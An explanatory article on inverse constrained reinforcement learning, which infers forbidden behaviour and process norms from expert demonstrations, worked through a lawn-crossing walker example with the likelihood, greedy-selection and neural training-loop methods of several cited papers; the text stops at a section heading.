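# Learning constraints and process norms from demonstrations with inverse constrained reinforcement learning

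## What does it mean to learn a constraint rather than a reward?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use an expert's behaviour to infer what the expert treats as forbidden. These methods take recordings of the behaviour and a description of the expert's goal, and return the prohibitions that would explain the recordings. An older family, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), starts with similar recordings but returns a reward function, a numerical description of what the expert wants.

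Suppose a walker has to reach a gate on the far side of a lawn. Walking takes effort, so every route has a negative reward. Crossing the lawn earns −2, following the path round its edge earns −4, and a long detour earns −6. The walker takes the path every day. Effort alone cannot explain this, because crossing the lawn is easier. IRL explains it by changing the reward, adding a dislike of treading on grass that outweighs the 2 points saved by crossing the lawn. ICRL keeps the reward the same and adds a rule that the lawn is off limits.

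Both explanations fit every walk so far, but they imply different routes if somebody closes the path. A walker for whom grass carries a 3-point penalty would then cross the lawn (−5 in total, compared with −6 for the detour), while a walker who regards the lawn as off limits would take the detour.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Both families of methods describe behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the agent is in some state *s* (where the walker stands) and picks an action *a* (which way to turn). Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to each state and action. "Markovian" means depending only on the present state and action, as the rule "Keep off the grass" does. "Do not cross the lawn twice in one day" depends on earlier crossings, so it is Markovian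 only if the state includes a count of them.

A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, such as a single walk to the gate by the path. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the path" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between the path and the lawn". A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts about 73% (0.9³) as much as an immediate one. The walker's trips are short, so γ can be 1 here and the rewards add up without discounting.

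A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost function *c*(*s*, *a*), which charges a number for each state and action, and a budget ε, the most that the agent may spend in expectation. The agent's problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \epsilon .$$

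Here *T* is the last step, and 𝔼 is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The policy must earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping its average total cost at or below ε. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) allows several cost functions, each with its own budget, and rules out negative costs.

Now suppose each crossing of the lawn has a cost of 1 and the other routes have a cost of 0. With a budget of 0, the constraint is hard, meaning it allows no violation. Since costs cannot be negative, even one crossing in a million trips would push the average above zero. The walker's best policy is to take the path every time, for a reward of −4. With a budget of 0.25, the constraint is soft, meaning it allows some violation as long as the expected total cost stays within the budget. The walker's best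 policy is then to cross the lawn on a quarter of trips and take the path on the rest, for an average reward of 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × (−4) = −3.5.

Soft constraints are looser than they may sound, because the budget limits the average and not the single trip. A walker who crosses the lawn today spends 1, four times the budget, and still complies if enough other trips stay off the grass. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent may even enter states whose cost far exceeds the budget, provided that it seldom gets there. That is the wrong shape for a rule such as "do not hit pedestrians". Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write the hard version as a demand on every step:

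$$P\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le 0\big)=1 \quad\text{for every } t .$$

The agent must satisfy the constraint with certainty at each moment. (Their *c* may go below zero, and any value of zero or less means "permitted".)

Replacing the limit with a penalty for crossing can also keep the walker within the budget. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost at which an unconstrained agent would respect the budget. An agent that faces this penalty maximises *r* − λ*c* instead of *r*, so the lawn is worth −2 − λ to the walker. If the penalty is below 2, the walker always crosses, and if it is above 2, the walker never does. At exactly 2, the lawn and the path are equally good, so crossing on a quarter of trips is as good a policy as any other. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best average reward rises as the budget loosens. Raising the budget from 0 to 0.25 increased that reward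 by half a point, which is 2 points per unit of budget. A limit and a well-chosen penalty can therefore produce the same behaviour, which is why a constraint is hard to tell from a strong preference.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward, while IRL infers a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes every policy optimal because no policy is better than any other. In the lawn example, any dislike of the grass worth 2 points or more makes the path a best choice. The feasible set contains every reward function, or in constraint learning every cost function, under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Identifiability is whether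 any amount of data can single out the true member of that set. A thousand more walks along the path would not show whether the dislike is worth 3 points or 30.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way of choosing that most constraint learners have since taken over. They describe each trajectory by its features (miles of motorway, say, or number of left turns) and look for a probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the expert's average feature counts. Many distributions do so. They pick the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread-out of them and so expresses no preference beyond what the data require. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result, this leads to a simple model: the expert takes a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.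 With the extra parameter β that Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include, the formula is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')},$$

where *R*(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and *Z* adds up the same exponential over every possible trajectory so that the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter β describes how closely the expert sticks to the goal. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser.

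With β = 1 and no rule about the lawn, the walker should cross it on about 87% of trips, take the path on 12% and take the detour on just under 2%. A walker who always takes the path would be very surprising, and ICRL methods commonly search for the prohibition that removes most of that surprise.

The model is an idealisation, but people's choices do resemble it. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested it on trips held out of the training data. On average, the route the model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7% for the best competing IRL model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

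### What a constraint learner needs and what it returns

ICRL inverts the constrained problem, as IRL inverts the ordinary one. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains that IRL aims to infer the reward that an expert optimises in an unconstrained setting, while inverse constraint learning (another name for ICRL) aims to infer the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. This known reward, called the nominal reward, is what the learner assumes the expert was pursuing, leaving aside any constraint. For the walker, it is the effort of each route.

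There are two reasons to assume that the reward is known. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first half is often easy to write down. A reward for minimising travel time takes one line of code, but the list of things a decent driver would never do to save a minute has no obvious end. Liu and colleagues give a more technical reason. Many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations, so fixing the reward removes one source of ambiguity.

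The learner also uses the nominal reward to decide which unused routes need explaining. Suppose the reward favors less effort, and a walker always keeps to the path, never taking a longer detour or cutting across the lawn. The detour takes more effort than the path, so avoiding it is no evidence of a ban. Only the lawn needs a rule to explain why the walker avoids it, because crossing it would take less effort.

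The expert must also obey a constraint in every demonstration for Scobee and Sastry's method to learn it, so a single walk across the lawn would rule out a ban on crossing it. The expert must pursue the nominal reward reasonably well too, because a walker who wandered at random would give up reward even when no constraint required it.

Most ICRL methods also need a way to simulate the environment, so that the learner can find out what an agent without the constraint would do. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns more the faster it reaches a goal and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter route, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained only in simulation takes the lower bridge, and the lion eats it when it does so in the real world. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge.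 By comparing the two routes, the learner can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, even though it has no information about the lion.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, similarly assume that the learner can observe task rewards but not costs, and that the demonstrations are safe. Researchers have relaxed each of these usual assumptions, generally making the problem more ambiguous.

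Methods differ in what they return. In small problems with hard constraints, the output is a list of forbidden state-action pairs. Scobee and Sastry build such lists from whole states ("never stand here"), whole actions ("never do this anywhere") and features ("never touch anything wet"). In large problems such a list would be endless, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to score how likely each state and action is to be permissible, from 0 to 1, and use one minus the score as the cost. Most methods also produce a policy that respects the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros return only a policy, based on estimates of how safe each state is. That may be enough for the original task, but it leaves no explicit constraint to inspect or to transfer to a different task, different dynamics or a different agent.

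Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because, even with the reward fixed, several different constraints may explain the same behaviour equally well. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. A larger set risks banning whatever the expert happened not to do.

A program that learns constraints from demonstrations can mistake places that nobody had a reason to visit for forbidden ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows this error in an experiment on a grid of 36 tiles. The experiment simulated two kinds of traveller, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and forbade both from entering water. The program received ten trips by each kind, shuffled and unlabelled. It had no nominal reward, so it had to infer the travellers' preferences as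 well as the constraint. It correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that neither kind of traveller had visited.

### Why constraints might suit norms and process values

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow. It may be a prohibition (keep off the lawn) or an obligation (close the gate behind you). A process value concerns how an outcome comes about, not just the outcome itself. For example, two walkers may reach the gate at the same moment, one by the path and the other over newly sown grass, and an onlooker may approve of the first but disapprove of the second.

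Constraints may fit norms like keeping off the grass better than rewards do, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. Many norms don't allow that trade. A gardener wouldn't accept being in a hurry as a reason to cross the lawn. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) makes the same point about self-driving cars, which absolutely must avoid collisions rather than just weigh them against other goals.

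Members of a group also share norms even when their goals differ. In Shah and colleagues' example, city drivers may be aggressive or cautious and may want the shortest route or a scenic one, but the same speed limits and lane boundaries apply to them all. A learner that separated the shared rules from individual preferences could pass the rules on to a newcomer with quite different goals. People also leave norms out when they give instructions. Anwar and colleagues observe that someone who sets out to drive across town quickly will still obey traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by, because human communication relies on unspoken constraints. These constraints show up in people's behaviour even though no one writes them into a reward function.

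Rewards can also express preferences about process. The function *r*(*s*, *a*) applies to every step, so it can represent a walker's dislike of grass as well as the goal of reaching the gate. So the case for constraints has to be that some process values rule options out instead of being weighed against other goals. This is surely not true of all of them, since a walker may like a shady route but give it up when late.

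Obligations are also hard to express as a list of forbidden state-action pairs, because such a list can only prohibit actions. "Close the gate" can become "do not walk away while the gate is open", but only if the state includes whether the gate is open.

The word "constraint" also covers more than norms. Scobee and Sastry imagine a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Recordings of one car on one road never show more than 100 km/h or 4 m/s². The speed limit comes from the law and the acceleration limit from the engine's strength. The learner represents both in the same way, as things the car does not do, although only the speed limit is a norm.

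### A short history

The idea of inferring purposes from behaviour came from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the objective that a given control rule optimises for a given system. Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell first formulated it for MDPs in 2000. Ziebart and colleagues added the maximum-entropy model in 2008. In all of this work, researchers inferred the objective and took any constraints as known.

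The theory of constrained decisions developed separately. Eitan Altman's 1999 account of constrained MDPs supplied the framework of costs and budgets used by Anwar and colleagues, among many others. It addresses the forward problem, in which the designer specifies the costs and budgets and looks for the best policy that stays within the budgets.

Chou and colleagues combined the two in 2018. Earlier work had inferred the objective with the constraints given, but they took the objective as given and inferred constraints that hold across many tasks. They fixed the objective because, if a constraint is treated as just another penalty, the learner cannot tell whether the demonstrator made a movement to avoid the penalty or to do the task better. What it infers is then hard to transfer to a task with a different objective. Their method assumes that any way of doing the task that scores better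 on the objective than the expert's must violate a constraint.

Chou and colleagues could identify which constraints were possible but, as Scobee and Sastry objected, had no principled way to rank them. In 2019, Scobee and Sastry used the maximum-entropy model to rank constraints in problems with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2021 by using neural networks and a simulator, and they named the problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, including work on random environments, scarce data, unknown rewards and several agents at once.

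The control-theory branch continued under the name of constrained inverse optimal control. Its methods use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any locally optimal solution to a constrained problem has to satisfy. They need few demonstrations, but they usually require knowing the system's equations of motion and the general form of the constraint. ICRL needs neither, but according to Zhang and colleagues it usually requires a great deal of trial and error, during which the learner may break the constraint being learned. Even the main method that works from a fixed dataset needs examples of behaviour that may violate the constraint. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues published a hybrid that uses only compliant demonstrations. It learns from them how the system moves, generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as probably forbidden. In simulated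 control tasks it recovered constraints more accurately than earlier fixed-dataset methods and produced safer policies.

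## How can a prohibition be inferred from what an expert does not do?

Demonstrations from an expert who follows the rules show only permitted behaviour. Suppose a walker never crosses the lawn on the way to a gate. This alone doesn't show that crossing is forbidden, because the walker also never hops to the gate on one leg, and most things people never do are allowed. Chou and colleagues use the nominal reward to single out the lawn, since crossing it would have been easier and the walker still took another route.

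### Easier routes that the expert declined

For each demonstration, the program looks for other routes with the same start and goal that respect the known limits, such as the walker's top speed, and take less effort than the demonstration. It treats each of these routes as breaking some unknown rule.

On open ground there are infinitely many easier routes, so the program samples them with a technique called hit-and-run. It treats each whole route as a point in a space with many dimensions. Starting from a point inside the set of easier routes, it picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. After enough moves, the sample spreads evenly over the set.

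Next, the program divides the ground into cells and looks for a label *O*(*z*) for each cell *z*, with 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted, such that

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{easier route}} O(z)\ge 1 .$$

Every cell on a demonstration is therefore permitted, and every easier route contains at least one forbidden cell.

Knowing only that a route crosses at least one forbidden tile is weak evidence about which tiles are forbidden. Suppose an easier route crosses five lawn tiles that appear in no demonstration. There are 32 ways to label five tiles as permitted or forbidden, and the expert's avoidance of the route rules out only the labelling in which all five are permitted. If other demonstrations did pass over four of the tiles, the fifth would have to be forbidden. Chou and colleagues reduce the number of candidate cells by altering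 one short stretch of a demonstration at a time and keeping the rest. A follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), uses the same technique but no longer needs the system's equations of motion in closed form.

On a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are about 33.6 million possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and taking into account the easier routes the expert avoided reduced them to 3. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the three sets differ only over two cells, and no task on that grid offers an easier route through just one of them.

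There is also a general limit on what this reasoning can prove. To show that one cell is forbidden, the program needs an easier route on which every other cell is permitted. The cells just before and just after the suspect must then be permitted ground, so the suspect lies within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. Chou and colleagues turn this into a theorem: demonstrations can establish for certain only an outer shell of the region, one step thick. For a walker with a one-metre stride, they could prove that the outer metre of the lawn is off limits but would leave the middle undecided. (This hardly matters to walkers, who have to cross the edge to reach the middle.)

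So far, a route that saves 1% of the effort has counted the same as one that saves half of it. That is reasonable for a perfect expert, but people often overlook small savings. When Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car, they had to soften the rule. They counted a route as certainly forbidden only if it took less than 90% of the driver's effort. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of a violation fell from 1 to 0, with a 5% saving giving a probability of 0.5. The errors were larger than in their other experiments. They chose the 90% threshold themselves, and a general method would need a model of how people choose among routes.

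### Scoring a ban by the routes it removes

Scobee and Sastry took that model from maximum-entropy IRL. Write *C* for a set of bans, and let the reward absorb the parameter β. A trajectory that breaks a ban has probability 0, and any other trajectory has probability

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'\ \text{permitted by}\ C} e^{R(\tau')} .$$

The only change from the unconstrained model is that *Z* sums over fewer trajectories. Each prohibition removes some trajectories, which shrinks *Z* and raises the probability of every remaining trajectory by the same factor.

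In the lawn example, only the ratios between the routes' weights matter, so we can give the path a weight of 1. The lawn earns 2 points more reward than the path, so its weight is *e*² ≈ 7.39. The detour earns 2 points less than the path, so its weight is *e*⁻² ≈ 0.135. With no bans, the weights sum to 8.52 and the path's probability is 1/8.52 = 0.117. Banning only the lawn reduces the sum to 1.135 and raises the path's probability to 0.881. Banning only the detour barely changes the sum, so the path's probability rises only to 0.119.

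If the *N* demonstrations are independent and all of them obey the bans, the probability of the whole set 𝒟 is the product

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}}\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}} e^{R(\tau)} .$$

If even one demonstration breaks a ban, the probability is 0. The nominal reward and the recordings fix everything in this formula except *Z*(*C*), so the likeliest set of bans is the one that makes *Z* smallest without touching a demonstration. Now let *p* be the probability, in the model without bans, that the expert takes one of the trajectories that *C* removes. Then *Z*(*C*) is (1 − *p*) times the original sum, and the bans multiply the probability of the demonstrations by (1 − *p*)⁻ᴺ. The search comes down to

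$$C^{*}=\arg\max_{C}\; P(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ removes}\mid\text{no bans})\quad\text{with no demonstration among them.}$$

The best prohibition to infer is the one that rules out the most behavior that the learner expected but did not see. This is a weighted version of Chou and colleagues' idea. A route the expert did not take is still evidence of a prohibition, and the evidence is stronger the higher the route's reward would have been.

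Here is the calculation for a walker who takes the path ten times out of ten.

| Off limits | Probability of the path on one trip | Probability of ten path walks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.117 | 5 in 10 billion |
| Detour only | 0.119 | 6 in 10 billion |
| Lawn only | 0.881 | 0.28 |
| Lawn and detour | 1 | 1 |

Banning the lawn makes the ten walks about 570 million times as probable. Banning both the lawn and the detour makes them more probable still, but this is overfitting, since nothing about the walker's behaviour suggests that the detour is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry point out that this happens in every problem. If any combination of bans is allowed, the one with the highest likelihood forbids everything the expert did not do.

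Chou and colleagues' method would leave the detour undecided. The likelihood method favours banning it, because the model assumes that the expert is a little erratic. With only the lawn closed, the model predicts that the walker will take the detour on 12% of trips. Ten trips without a detour are therefore mild evidence that something stopped the walker, and the double ban comes out 3.6 times as likely as the lawn ban. This result also depends on treating every set of bans as equally plausible beforehand. Anyone who initially thought the double ban four times less plausible than the lawn ban would still favour the lawn ban after seeing the data.

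### Keeping the list of bans short

Liu and colleagues build the usual preference for few bans into the formula. They take the logarithm of the probability that the bans remove and subtract a penalty α for each ban. In the lawn example, any penalty above about 0.02 removes the spurious ban on the detour. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, criticise an earlier method that counted how often each action appeared in the demonstrations. Because it has no preference for few bans, they expect it to report many constraints that do not exist.

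Comparing every possible combination of bans is impractical, because each extra candidate doubles the number of combinations. Scobee and Sastry therefore build the list one ban at a time. Each candidate is a minimal constraint, which forbids a single state, action or feature. The program discards any candidate that a demonstration violates. For each of the others, it calculates what share of the trajectories expected under the current list would break the ban. It adds the ban with the largest share, recalculates the expected trajectories under the longer list, and repeats the process.

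The share has to count trajectories, not visits, because a trip that crosses the same tile three times is still one trajectory that the ban would remove. The standard maximum-entropy calculation gives expected visits, so Scobee and Sastry changed it to record, step by step, only the first time a trajectory touches each state, action or feature. A ban can also leave a state with no permitted action. The program then forbids the actions that lead to that state as well, and works backwards until no such dead ends remain.

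All three kinds of candidate are scored on the same scale, so the learner can use the data to choose between "never stand on this tile", "never step diagonally" and "never touch grass". If the lawn has many tiles, it will choose a ban on grass over a ban on one tile, because the ban on grass removes every crossing rather than only those that use that tile. Features can also make learning much quicker. Chou and colleagues simulated a robot crossing hilly ground, where it would slip on any slope of 0.05 or steeper. One demonstration was enough to recover that limit exactly, because the program only had to label about thirty bands of steepness and could ignore where on the hillside each slope was.

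Adding bans one by one can miss the best combination. Suppose tile A lies on 41% of the expected routes and tile B on a different 41%, while tile C lies on 42%, half of them shared with A and half with B. The program picks C first, because 42% is the largest share. Adding A or B then removes only another 20%, for a total of 62%, although A and B together would have removed 82%. Scobee and Sastry prove that the loss can never be much worse than this. After *i* bans, the program has removed at least a fraction

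$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best possible set of *i* bans would remove. The fraction is 100% for one ban, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never drops below 63%. The guarantee concerns how much probability the bans remove, and a list can do well by that measure and still contain false ones.

The program also needs to know when to stop. It compares the model's predictions with the recordings by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

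$$D(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\tau}P_{\mathcal D}(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid C)} .$$

Here *P*<sub>𝒟</sub>(τ) is the share of the demonstrations that follow trajectory τ. The program stops adding bans when the best remaining one would reduce the divergence by no more than a set threshold. For the walker who always takes the path, the divergence is 2.14 with no bans. The lawn ban reduces it by 2.02, and the detour ban then reduces it by the remaining 0.127. With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry settled on for their own experiments, the program would accept both bans. With a threshold of 0.2, it would accept only the lawn ban, which is the correct one.

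The reduction equals −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is here the share of currently expected trajectories that the new ban removes. With a threshold of 0.1, the program therefore accepts any ban that removes more than about 9.5% of them. The number of demonstrations does not appear in this formula, but extra demonstrations still help by showing the expert doing things that the program might otherwise have banned. A hundred trips will almost certainly include a detour if walkers are as erratic as the model assumes, and one detour is enough to rule out the false ban. But if walkers are steadier than that and never take the detour, the false ban remains however many trips are recorded.

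The scale of the rewards matters for the same reason. Doubling all the rewards in the example amounts to assuming a more careful walker. The lawn ban then reduces the divergence by 4.0 but the detour ban by only 0.018, so a threshold of 0.1 gives the right answer. Shah and colleagues call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step in their version of the method, and they report that values from 0.01 to 2 have worked in earlier research. With a single kind of expert, a threshold of 0.01 accepts a ban that removes 1% of the expected trajectories, while a threshold of 2 requires a ban to remove 86%.

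### What the experiments found

Scobee and Sastry first tested the program on a simulated grid of 9 by 9 cells. An agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner by a short route, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. The true rules forbade certain cells, certain actions and a feature of the ground. Given 100 demonstrations, the program correctly identified a feature, an action and some cells as forbidden. It never found the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner has almost no use for that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was to be expected even without a ban.

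They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging each result over ten new sets of demonstrations. Lowering the threshold increased the proportion of bans that were false, and adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model's predictions matched the demonstrations very closely even though many of its bans were false, so a close fit is poor evidence that the constraints are right. The demonstrations in these tests came from the same model of behaviour that the program assumes, which makes the task easier than learning from real people.

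In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, and the program divided the floor into squares one foot wide. Scobee and Sastry estimated the nominal reward by applying ordinary maximum-entropy IRL to walks through the same space without the obstacle. This avoids the need to know the reward beforehand, but it requires recordings from before the constraint existed. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but enough that a walker who avoided them would be unlikely to enter the rest. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares, at the risk of adding more false ones.

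The volunteers avoided a physical object, and the program would have treated a patch of floor they avoided out of politeness the same way. The experiment supports the claim that the method can detect what people steer around, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can detect norms.

The size of the improvement in likelihood does not cleanly separate true bans from false ones. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to settings where actions sometimes go wrong, and ran it on another simulated grid with 100 demonstrations. The first three bans raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains tailed off after the fourth. The fifth was still a true constraint. The sixth, at the very edge of the area the demonstrations covered, was false, and the method missed real constraints beyond that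 edge.

More recent results look better. Shah and colleagues ran their version 50 times on small grids with two kinds of traveller and a threshold of 0.05. On average it found 95.5% of the forbidden cells, and 87% of the cells it marked were forbidden. However, a grid whose forbidden cells lie close to the natural routes is a favourable case.

### Only tempting violations leave a trace

All of these methods infer a ban from the difference between what the expert did and what the expert would have done without the ban. If the expert would have avoided an action anyway, its absence is not evidence of a ban. In Shah and colleagues' grid example, banning an unvisited cell on an optimal route greatly improves the fit, while banning one in a far corner makes almost no difference. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues, an agent takes a longer route around the middle row of a grid. A ban on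 the middle row explains the extra steps. Further bans on the top and bottom rows are equally consistent with the behaviour but explain nothing more.

A learner of this kind will therefore find the rules that people give something up to obey and miss the rest, however important they are. Walkers who keep to the path give strong evidence that crossing the lawn is forbidden, but no evidence about whether they may set fire to the gate, because burning it would not get anyone through faster. The absence of such a rule from the learner's list is no evidence about whether the expert holds it. False bans tend to fall on actions that the expert happened not to take but could well have taken, given the model's assumption about how erratic people are.

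Researchers can design demonstrations that give the expert more reason to cross a constraint's boundary. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose the start and goal of each demonstration so that the shortest permitted route is likely to run along the part of the boundary about which the learner is least certain. Routes between randomly chosen points often stay clear of the boundary and so reveal little about its shape. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, similarly show that a learner can recover straight-edged constraints exactly if the expert touches each one at enough different points and the learner knows how many constraints there are and when the expert is touching them. When the learner lacks that knowledge, they too add constraints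 one at a time until the improvement falls below a threshold.

People sometimes give in to temptation, and a single lapse rules out a ban, however many demonstrations comply. Suppose the recordings contain 999 walks by the path and one across the lawn. The program could still ban the detour, but that would reduce the divergence by only 0.016, and the threshold is 0.1. It therefore stops without banning anything, and its model predicts that people will cross the lawn on 87% of trips. If that one person had only cut a corner of the lawn, the program could still have banned the other tiles one by one, but not the grass as a whole. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem. Their method needs someone who already knows what counts as a violation to remove the violations from the recordings before learning begins.

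## How do the methods handle large problems, chance and imperfect demonstrators?

Scobee and Sastry's program scores every candidate ban. That works on a grid of 81 cells, but a simulated four-legged robot may have a state of 113 continuous numbers, which makes it impossible to list all of its states. Scobee and Sastry also assume that actions have predictable effects and that demonstrations contain no violations. Later methods relax all of these requirements, but they usually have a harder optimisation problem to solve and weaker guarantees.

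### The training loop

For large problems, researchers replace the search through bans with a loop. The program first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible with no constraint. It then compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's, raises the penalty for anything the policy does that the expert does not, and retrains the policy. It repeats the comparison and retraining until the policy behaves like the expert.

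In the lawn example, the first policy crosses the lawn because that is the easiest route. The expert never crosses it, so the program puts a cost on the lawn. The next policy takes the path, and the loop ends. Other problems can take more rounds. In a grid example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, closing the direct route sends the second policy down another route that the expert avoided, so the program has to close that one too. The program never needs a list of every possible ban, because the policies it trains reveal which violations make the task easier.

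The survey writes the loop as an optimisation problem with three levels. Let *R*<sub>E</sub> and *C*<sub>E</sub> be the average total reward and cost of the expert's demonstrations, and let *R*<sub>π</sub> and *C*<sub>π</sub> be the same averages for the policy. Leaving out the terms that encourage some randomness in the policy, the objective is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[(R_E-R_\pi)+\lambda\,(C_\pi-C_E-\epsilon)\Big].$$

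The innermost level finds the policy π that minimises the bracket by earning reward and avoiding cost. The middle level sets the Lagrange multiplier λ, which rises while the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by more than the budget ε and falls otherwise. The outermost level adjusts the cost function *c* to make the bracket large, by assigning high costs to steps that are common in the policy's behaviour and rare in the expert's.

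This problem takes a lot of computation to solve because the best policy changes whenever the cost function does. Measuring the effect of one change to that function can take a full run of reinforcement learning.

It is also unstable. The walker with a budget of 0.25 overspends whenever the multiplier λ is below 2 and underspends whenever it is above 2, so the program keeps raising and lowering λ. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) reports similar oscillation in its experiments. The result can also depend on the multiplier's starting value and on how fast the program changes it. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues) warns that, for this reason, the final policy is not guaranteed to obey the constraint it has learned.

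When the budget is zero, only the product of the cost and the multiplier matters, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Some researchers have therefore asked whether ordinary IRL, which learns a single penalty, would work as well.

### A classifier in place of a list

Anwar and colleagues made the loop work with continuous states by training a neural network ζ to score each step between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a trajectory is the product of its steps' scores, and this product replaces the yes-or-no test for violations in the maximum-entropy formula. The program then adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction

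$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j).$$

The first sum runs over the *N* demonstrations and raises their scores, while the second runs over *M* trajectories from the current policy and lowers theirs. When the two groups of trajectories look alike, the sums cancel and learning stops.

Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity penalty to keep the list of bans short. The penalty is proportional to 1 − ζ for each trajectory the network evaluates, and it serves the same purpose as the fixed penalty per ban in a small problem.

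The network's scores never quite reach 1, so every step uses a tiny amount of the constraint budget, and a budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore train with a very small positive budget, even though they are looking for hard constraints.

They also avoid retraining the policy after every adjustment. The program reuses old trajectories and weights each step by its new score divided by its old one. A step whose score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 counts half as much, because a policy trained on the new scores would take it less often. These weights become unreliable as the constraint moves further from the one that produced the trajectories, so the program retrains the policy once an estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies passes a set limit.

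The classifier gets conflicting training signals on steps that the expert and the policy share. Every walk to the gate starts at the same place, so the first sum pushes that place's score up while the second pushes it down. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that these conflicts slow training and can make safe states look forbidden. To address this, Peng and Billard proposed in 2024 to first identify the steps that are reliably infeasible, and only then train a classifier to separate them from the demonstrations.

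### When actions have uncertain results

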